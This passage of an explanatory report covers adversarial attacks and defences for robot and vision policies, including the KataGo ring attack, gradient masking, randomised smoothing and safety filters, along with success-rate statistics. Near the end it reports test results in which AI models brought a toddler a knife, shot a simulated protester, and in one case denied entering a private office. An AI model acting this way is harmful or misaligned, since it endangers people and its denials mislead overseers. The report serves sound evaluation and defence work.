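A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested newer training methods and larger networks, 456 models in all, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022). In a driving simulator, most networks with ordinary training completed 200 runs in familiar conditions without leaving the road. No network trained against large perturbations drove safely, and adversarial training also made driving worse in unfamiliar autumn conditions. They concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order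 of magnitude.

The gesture results were more encouraging. The table compares two sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. *Weight perturbation* means that training also makes damaging changes to the network's weights.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
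| Large | Adversarial, 8/255 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large | Adversarial, 8/255, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Weight perturbation made the large network robust without reducing its accuracy, though the small ordinary network was still more accurate. The robustness figures come from a different set of images and a fairly simple attack, so a stronger attack would probably lower them.

Recent results for vision-language-action models also suggest a smaller loss of performance under normal conditions. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes training against disturbances to both the model's inputs and its actions. The trained model did better than π0 under all 17 disturbances tested and succeeded 95.5% of the time without disturbances. It also performed better under external forces, which were not part of its training.

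Builders may not have to repeat adversarial training for every task. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how adversarial training changed the weights of image encoders on some tasks, then added the average change to models for other tasks. Averaging changes that point in different directions shortens the result, so they rescaled it using the lengths of the original changes. On a real robot arm attacked with printed patches, the average success rate rose from 20.3% to 45.8%, but the method did not protect against every kind of attack.

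Making a robot robust to one kind of change can remove information it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) is about VLAs that become blind to colour when made robust to changes in lighting, which would be a serious fault in a robot asked for the red cup.

### Training against physical disturbances

The same method can search for physical disturbances that make a policy fail, instead of changes to pixels. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues trained policies for four simulated machines while using the gradient to choose disturbances to the machines' motion or changes in properties such as mass and friction. On a pole-balancing task, a policy trained against motion disturbances chosen this way withstood random ones much better than a policy trained on random ones.

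It was unclear whether training against the worst changes in mass and friction worked substantially better than varying them randomly, which takes much less computation and resembles domain randomisation. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers trained 15 policies of each kind and compared only the best. They did not test a real robot. Shi and colleagues' retrained walking robot, which withstood new attacking programs in simulation, is better evidence for this approach.

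### A Go program that loses to a weak player

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in over 97% of games. The attack worked even though the board game Go should be an easy place to build a robust system, because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well against an attacker is already the aim.

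Researchers trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

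The researchers blocked this trick with a rule against early passing and trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. This attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

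KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network. The table includes the number of positions the defended program examined before each move.

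| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made positions | Never lost to the original ring attacker | Lost 91% of games at 512 positions per move; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 81% at 512 positions and 42% at 65,536, to different attackers |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original ring attacker at 512 positions | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions |

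Most of the successful new attackers still used rings. The rings differed in size or in the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a person defending against them. The defended programs had apparently learned to counter particular examples of the attack rather than the attack in general. One new attacker instead induced KataGo to give away two stones in a way that later brought a dead group back to life.

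The transformer also failed, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that learns by playing itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a faster way to find varied attacks could make adversarial training much more effective.

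### More time to think

A program can also use more computation for each decision. When Wang and colleagues let the original KataGo examine a million positions per move, it lost 82% of games to the ring attacker. At ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72%. Searching further ahead is only a partial defence, because the program uses the same flawed network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

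Extra search helped more after the nine rounds of training. One new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. But a different attacker won 42% of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move, so the benefit depends on the attack. A robot arm that acts 50 times a second has little time to search this much, although it could search for longer before a rare, irreversible action.

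### Combining networks and image sizes

Two ensembles on RobustBench combine an accurate network with a robust one. Both have about 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images, and their robust accuracy is 69.7% and 68.1%. A similar robust network alone has 93.25% accuracy on unaltered images and 70.69% robust accuracy. Combining networks therefore recovers about two points of accuracy on unaltered images but loses one to three points of robust accuracy.

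Another design, the *multi-resolution self-ensemble*, has one network classify the same image at several sizes and combines the answers. An attacker therefore needs a pattern that works at most of the sizes. Researchers who attacked this defence reported that it failed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* then pointed out that their code had allowed changes larger than the stated budget, and that the defence kept some robustness when attacks stayed within that budget. A tester should therefore check that the final change to each image is within the budget before reporting that a defence has failed.

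### Why many defences fail later tests

Many defences appear to work because they stop an attack from finding a damaging change, even though the change still exists. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.13 doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack has no direction to follow. But adding 0.03 to the pixel raises the rounded value from 0.1 to 0.2, which is a larger change than the attacker made.

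An *adaptive attack* is designed for the particular defence. Against a defence that rounds values, the attacker could calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the resulting image on the complete system. Against a defence that uses randomness, they can average the gradient over many random draws. They can also compute the change to the image on a similar, undefended network and use it against the defended one.

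RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported for each defence, alongside its AutoAttack score:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing small variations inside the network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A layer designed to settle into stable states | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The defence in the top row would have set a new record if it had been tested only with AutoAttack. Four other published defences have robust accuracy of 0% to 1.35%, although their ordinary accuracy is 89% to 94%. Researchers often adjust a defence until existing attacks fail, which can reward gradient masking as much as real robustness.

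Stalder and colleagues found signs of masking in their own preprocessing filter. Under ordinary attacks, the filter's advantage grew when attack budgets exceeded those used in training. Most of this extra advantage disappeared under an attack designed to bypass the filter, but a smaller improvement remained.

### Choosing and checking a defence

The case for adversarial training is strongest when the likely attack is known and the builder can accept some loss of ordinary performance. If stickers are the main concern for the arm with the plug, that means training it on printed patches, then repeating all the ordinary trials, including those close to the socket. Noise and filtering are worth trying when computing is limited, but smoothing could blur the fine detail the arm needs for a 2 mm correction. An ensemble suits a system that must keep its ordinary accuracy and can run several networks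 fast enough. Conventional limits on force and speed work whichever pattern the attacker finds, but they can't make the arm complete its task.

A defence is suspect if its evidence comes only from attacks that existed before it, or if it includes rounding, filtering or randomness that the attack did not take into account. A large improvement with no loss of accuracy and no extra computing also calls for a closer look. The best check is to have someone who did not build the system design a new attack on all of it, with a realistic amount of computing. The new attackers that beat the Go program after its nine rounds of training used between about 5% and 26% as much computing as the program itself, so a much shorter search could have missed them.

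## Proving limits and counting trials

A proof can rule out every damaging change within the budget, whereas a failed attack may only mean that the search missed one. However, the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, and the real arm may differ from that description. Trials use the real arm but cover only the situations that happen to come up.

### A label that provably cannot change

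*Randomised smoothing* gives any image classifier a provable limit. It works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise of typical size σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.

Suppose the classifier gives the top label to a share p₁ of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up to a share p₂. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every change with a total distance below

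R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With noise of 0.25, a top label at 99% and a runner-up at 1%, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. In the example, a change of 0.25 can lower the top label's share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of 0.5 can lower it to 63%. At 0.58 the share could reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

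A radius of 0.58 is small, however. On a 224 by 224 image, it allows 1,000 of the 150,528 colour values to change by about 5 steps out of 255 each. Changing every value by the common budget of 8/255 gives a distance of about 12. A sticker that covers 5% of the image and shifts the colours there by half their range gives a distance of about 43, so this guarantee does not cover it.

Noise also makes images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label stays the same under any change within the given radius.

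| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

In the first row, the true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 49% and 67%. Attacks can lower the upper figure, and better proofs can raise the lower one. Later methods use a second network to remove the noise before classifying the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that this network misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle them raised certified accuracy to a record.

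Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so even this proof relies on counting trials. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which software labels a sample of noisy copies and computes a lower limit for p₁ at a chosen confidence. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25, if every copy gets the same label, 100 copies give a radius of 0.38, 1,000 give 0.62, and 100,000 give only 0.95.

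Processing that many copies would be far too slow for a robot. A policy like π0.5, which takes 76 ms per chunk, would need almost 13 minutes to process 10,000 copies one after another. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds that the technique was designed for classification, whereas most robot policies output movements.

*LipNeXt* (2026) scales a different approach to networks with a billion parameters. Its networks are built to limit how far the output can move when the input changes by a given distance. If the gap between the top two scores is 2 and a change of distance 1 can narrow it by at most 4, no change below 0.5 can alter the answer. This needs no sampling, so the guarantee is certain rather than 99.9% likely. However, the builder has to design the network this way from the start and can't apply the method to a finished policy.

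### From one image to a whole rollout

A guarantee for one image does not cover the next one. The arm's movement produces the next image, which may have a guarantee with a smaller radius or none. Keeping the action the same is also not enough if the action was wrong, and an attacker may shift the socket instead of altering the image.

Attackers can also learn as they go. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an attacker who observes the first steps can save the strongest changes for the moments that matter most. The paper's solution is to add noise to every observation and prove a limit on the total reward, even if individual actions change. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the limit is

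success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where p is the success rate with noise alone and B is the attacker's total budget for the whole rollout. If the arm succeeds in 95% of rollouts with σ = 0.25, an attacker with B = 0.25 can reduce this to no less than 74%. Spread evenly over 1,500 images, that budget is only 0.006 per image.

*CROP* (2021) instead sets a separate budget for each time step, which suits a sticker better because the sticker appears in every image. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves limits on the total reward without first dividing it into thresholds. All these guarantees cover only changes to what the policy observes, so they do not apply when a plug slips in the gripper.

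### Proving that a controller settles

Other proofs cover the drift that small errors cause. A *Lyapunov function* V gives each state of the system a number, much like the height of a ball in a bowl. To prove that a neural controller brings the plug to the centre line, a builder needs a V that meets three conditions:

- V is zero when the plug is on target.
- V is positive in every other state.
- Each step under the controller lowers V, from every other state in a region that consists of all states with V below some limit.

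The plug then cannot leave the region and must approach the target. For the plug's sideways deviation x, the simplest choice is V = x².

The third condition is the hard one to check because the region contains infinitely many states. Verification software divides the region into small cells and calculates the range of outputs the network can produce in each. Suppose that for every deviation between 1.0 and 1.1 mm, the network moves the plug back by between 0.2 and 0.5 mm. The new deviation is then between 0.5 and 0.9 mm, so V falls throughout that cell and the software can go on to the next.

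New errors at each step weaken the result slightly. If the network always removes between 5% and 60% of the deviation but each step adds up to 0.01 mm of error, V is certain to fall only when the deviation is above 0.2 mm. The proof then shows that the plug ends up within 0.2 mm of the centre line, which may be close enough for the socket.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. With 20 cells per quantity, six quantities need 64 million cells and twelve need about 4 quadrillion. Better software divides only the cells that fail, but published proofs still mostly concern small systems, such as a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole or a simplified drone. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* describes most formal verification as limited to networks much smaller than those in practical use.

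The proof also requires equations for how the system moves and, if the policy uses a camera, for what the camera will record. Neither exists for a plug scraping along the edge of a socket. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) illustrates the risk of substituting a model for the real system. A coding agent refined a charger-insertion program only in simulation, and the program failed in all 30 trials on the real robot. The robot could not even grasp the plug, probably because the program relied on close-range depth readings that the real sensor does not supply.

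### Overriding unsafe actions

A *safety filter* avoids most of these difficulties by ignoring the network's contents. It sits between the policy and the motors, passes on each action that it can show to be safe, and replaces the others with the nearest safe action. One common form uses a *barrier function* h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action only if

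h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

with γ between 0 and 1. Let h be the distance between the gripper and a person's hand, minus a safety margin, and let γ be 0.2. With 50 mm remaining, the arm may move up to 10 mm closer. If the policy commands 15 mm, the filter cuts this to 10. At the next step 40 mm remain, and the arm may move 8 mm closer. The distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

This guarantee assumes that the sensors measure the distance accurately, the filter predicts the next state correctly, and a safe action always exists. The last assumption can fail when the arm is moving fast. An arm travelling at 500 mm/s that can decelerate at 2,500 mm/s² needs 50 mm to stop, plus another 10 mm if the filter responds 20 ms late, so a filter that first acts when the arm is 30 mm away acts too late. If the hand can move too, the margin must also cover its fastest movement.

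Because the filter never examines the policy, it works with a vision-language-action model of any size. An ordinary computer can check a robot arm's position and speed limits at every control step. The main restriction is that someone has to express the danger as a formula. "Keep 20 mm away from a hand" is easy to express, while "don't give a child anything sharp" is not, since the software must first recognise the child and the knife. Satisfying the distance rules also doesn't mean the robot does its task, because an arm that never moves satisfies them all.

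Filters matter partly because the models rarely refuse. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which researchers asked three AI models to carry out five hazardous tasks on real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were spread evenly, each combination of model and task had 20 trials, so that model refused the task every time and the other 14 combinations produced two refusals in 280 trials.

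### What a number of trials can show

Suppose a robot completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so at 95% confidence the failure rate is at most 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

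At 1.65 minutes per insertion, 30,000 trials would take 34 days of continuous work, not counting resets. For the same reason, Butler and Finelli considered it infeasible to prove the reliability of life-critical software by experiment alone. Even a high success rate may not be enough. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right would make 100 mistakes a day.

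When some trials fail, the usual method finds every true success rate that could reasonably have produced the result. With 48 successes in 50 trials, the observed rate is 96%. A robot with a true rate of 86.3% would do at least this well 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.5% would do at least this badly 2.5% of the time. The 95% range therefore runs from about 86% to 99.5%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% range |
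|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 96% | 80–99.9% |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 96% | 94.6–97.1% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88–100% |

(The last range starts at 88% instead of 90% because it leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side, not 5% on one.)

Comparing two policies takes more trials than most people expect. A builder needs about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 90% to 95%.

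Reporting the best of several results also tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose a builder tests ten versions of a policy 20 times each, and each has a true success rate of 80%. There is a 51% chance that at least one version will succeed 19 or 20 times, and the builder may then report a rate of at least 95%. Estimating the winning version's rate from a new set of trials removes this bias.

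### Four reports from late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model of the same name in November. A humanoid robot used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and sort them into containers in the order the line needed them. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time, while a second model tracked the overall job. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration of the task or the speed of the line. The 95% range for the success rate could therefore be any of the first three in the table above, or something else.

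The unit of the success rate matters just as much. If 96% is the rate per part, the chance of handling 50 parts without a failure is 0.96^50, or 13%. This is the (1 − e)^n formula again, which is fair if no one corrects a missing bracket. If 96% is instead the rate per container of ten parts, the chance rises to 82%. A factory manager should also ask whether a dropped bracket that the robot picks up again counts as a failure, and whether a call for human help does.

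The 96% success rate applies to one job. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in Google's laboratory tests, the same model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. An earlier model succeeded in 0%, 29% and 0% of attempts, respectively.

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reported a success rate of 56% across 30 unfamiliar homes. This is a harder test than repeating one job in a prepared place, so a lower success rate doesn't imply a worse robot. The result probably includes several attempts per home, because 16 successes in 30 would be 53% and 17 would be 57%. Attempts in one home share the same floor, lighting and furniture, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts in different homes. If there were ten attempts in each home and all 300 were independent,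 the 95% confidence interval would be 50 to 62%. If every attempt in a home turned out the same way, there would in effect be only 30 trials, and the interval would be about 37 to 75%. The figure means little until we know whether people could step in, and how attempts were scored when they did.

*ACE-CaP-0* describes its trials much more specifically. The coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a separate program for each of eight tasks, such as inserting a charger, packing shoes and taking the cap off a bottle. During development, people could reset the scene up to ten times per task and guide the arms through demonstrations when the agent asked for them. The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times with no person or coding agent involved. A trial counted as a success if the robot achieved the task's objective.

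The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, or 92.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88 to 95%. They inserted the charger in all 30 trials and packed bags of bread in 25 of 30, or 83%, with an interval of 65 to 94%. For a user who mainly packs bread, the bread-packing rate is a better guide than the overall average.

These ranges apply only to the finished programs. The researchers developed each program only once, so we can't use the ranges to predict how good the next one would be if the agent started again. Thirty trials were also too few to show clearly that one charger program was better than the other. With simulation available, the program succeeded in all 30 trials, and without it, in 26. If the two programs were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time.

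Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In one set of real-robot tests, the top language model fully completes only 10% of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. These figures appear to include failed attempts, since Playground expects them to fall to 3 minutes and $12 if the model completes nine in ten tasks. If so, each attempt already costs about $12, and most of the $115 is spent on failed attempts.

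This does not contradict the 92%, because the programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 had hours of development on tasks that stayed the same, while Playground's figure is for the hardest tasks in a benchmark. Playground also reports that, across five benchmarks, the best policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Its forecast of nine in ten within a year assumes that this pace continues. Its headline comparison gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring the 2024 model π0, but this is only a relative measure, and a policy can nearly always beat a weak rival while still failing most of its tasks.

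### Safe in text, less safe with a robot

Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. Their developers have tested them for safety mainly in text, and those results may not carry over to robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in December, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given written descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and acted much less safely.

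Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Misperception could explain the first failure. A model can read in a written description that there is a toddler and a knife, but when it controls a robot it has to work this out for itself, so it can know the right rule and fail to apply it. Misperception can't explain the denials, because the model at least suspected the truth.

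Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so 30% and 62% are not estimates of how often robots would do this in real homes. They also ran the test in simulation, and a physical robot might do better or worse. The results are still a good reason not to accept a text test as evidence about a robot.

A clean record in such a simulation needs the same care. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) had models control a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Three other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never shot anyone. For a single scene with 30 runs, zero shootings is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%, and the result doesn't measure how a model behaves in untested scenes.

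### A checklist for a robustness claim

1. **Version.** Find out exactly which policy, controller and hardware produced the result. Any later change to one of them calls for new trials.
2. **Failure.** Get the written rule for success, including any time limit (as in Amin and colleagues' folding tasks), and ask how it treats damage, partial completion and repeated attempts.
3. **Help.** Ask who could take over, reset the scene or restart the robot. Count each takeover as a failure and work out the rate again.
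4. **Numbers.** Ask for successes and attempts, not a percentage, and calculate the range. With no failures, use 3/n. If attempts share a home, an object or a starting position, count those instead.
5. **Selection.** Ask how many policies, tasks and test runs there were before this result. If there were several, ask for a fresh set of trials.
6. **Conditions.** Compare the test's objects, lighting and surroundings with your own, and check that each trial ran from start to finish. Trials that start just before the delicate phase hide compounding error.
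7. **Attacks.** Ask for the budget, what the attacker knew, and whether someone designed an adaptive attack for this defence and adjusted it on live rollouts.
8. **Proofs.** Ask which changes the guarantee covers, whether it holds for one image or a whole rollout, and who measured its assumptions on the real machine.
9. **Consequences.** Multiply the highest plausible failure rate by the number of times the robot will do the task each day. At 200 insertions a day, 30 successes in 30 trials still allow for 20 failures a day, which may be acceptable for a charger but not for a syringe.
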